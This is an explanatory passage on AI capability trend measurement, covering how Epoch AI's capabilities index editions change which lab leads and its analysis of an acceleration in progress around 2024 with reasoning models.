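A new edition of the index can change which company was ahead. In an older edition, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and GPT-5.2 at 152.03, so Google led by about two points. In the September edition, the scores are 153.06 and 153.31, so OpenAI leads by 0.25 points. At the current pace, two points correspond to nearly two months of progress, about as much as most of the leads in dispute.

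### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI has found clearer evidence of an earlier acceleration. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and one based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even when the extra bend only fits noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data, predicted the results of the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out individual observations changed which curve predicted best.

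On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data support an acceleration in 2024 more firmly than they support any particular shape for it.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models on the results. Other skills may not have sped up as much.

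Even this bend is hard to date. Epoch AI dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, six months after the break in the ECI, although more than a year of later models was available for both analyses.

The episode also shows what a jump followed by a slope change looks like. When reasoning models arrived in September 2024, their trend line started 4.7 points above the old one, equal to almost nine months of progress at the old pace. If the old pace had resumed after that jump, the next record, three months later, would have been about 138.3 points. It was 142.67. Part of that rise came from comparing a small model, o1-mini, with the full o1, so it probably overstates how quickly the new slope became visible. By contrast, Anthropic's next record after Mythos Preview was within a tenth of a point of the value expected at the old pace.
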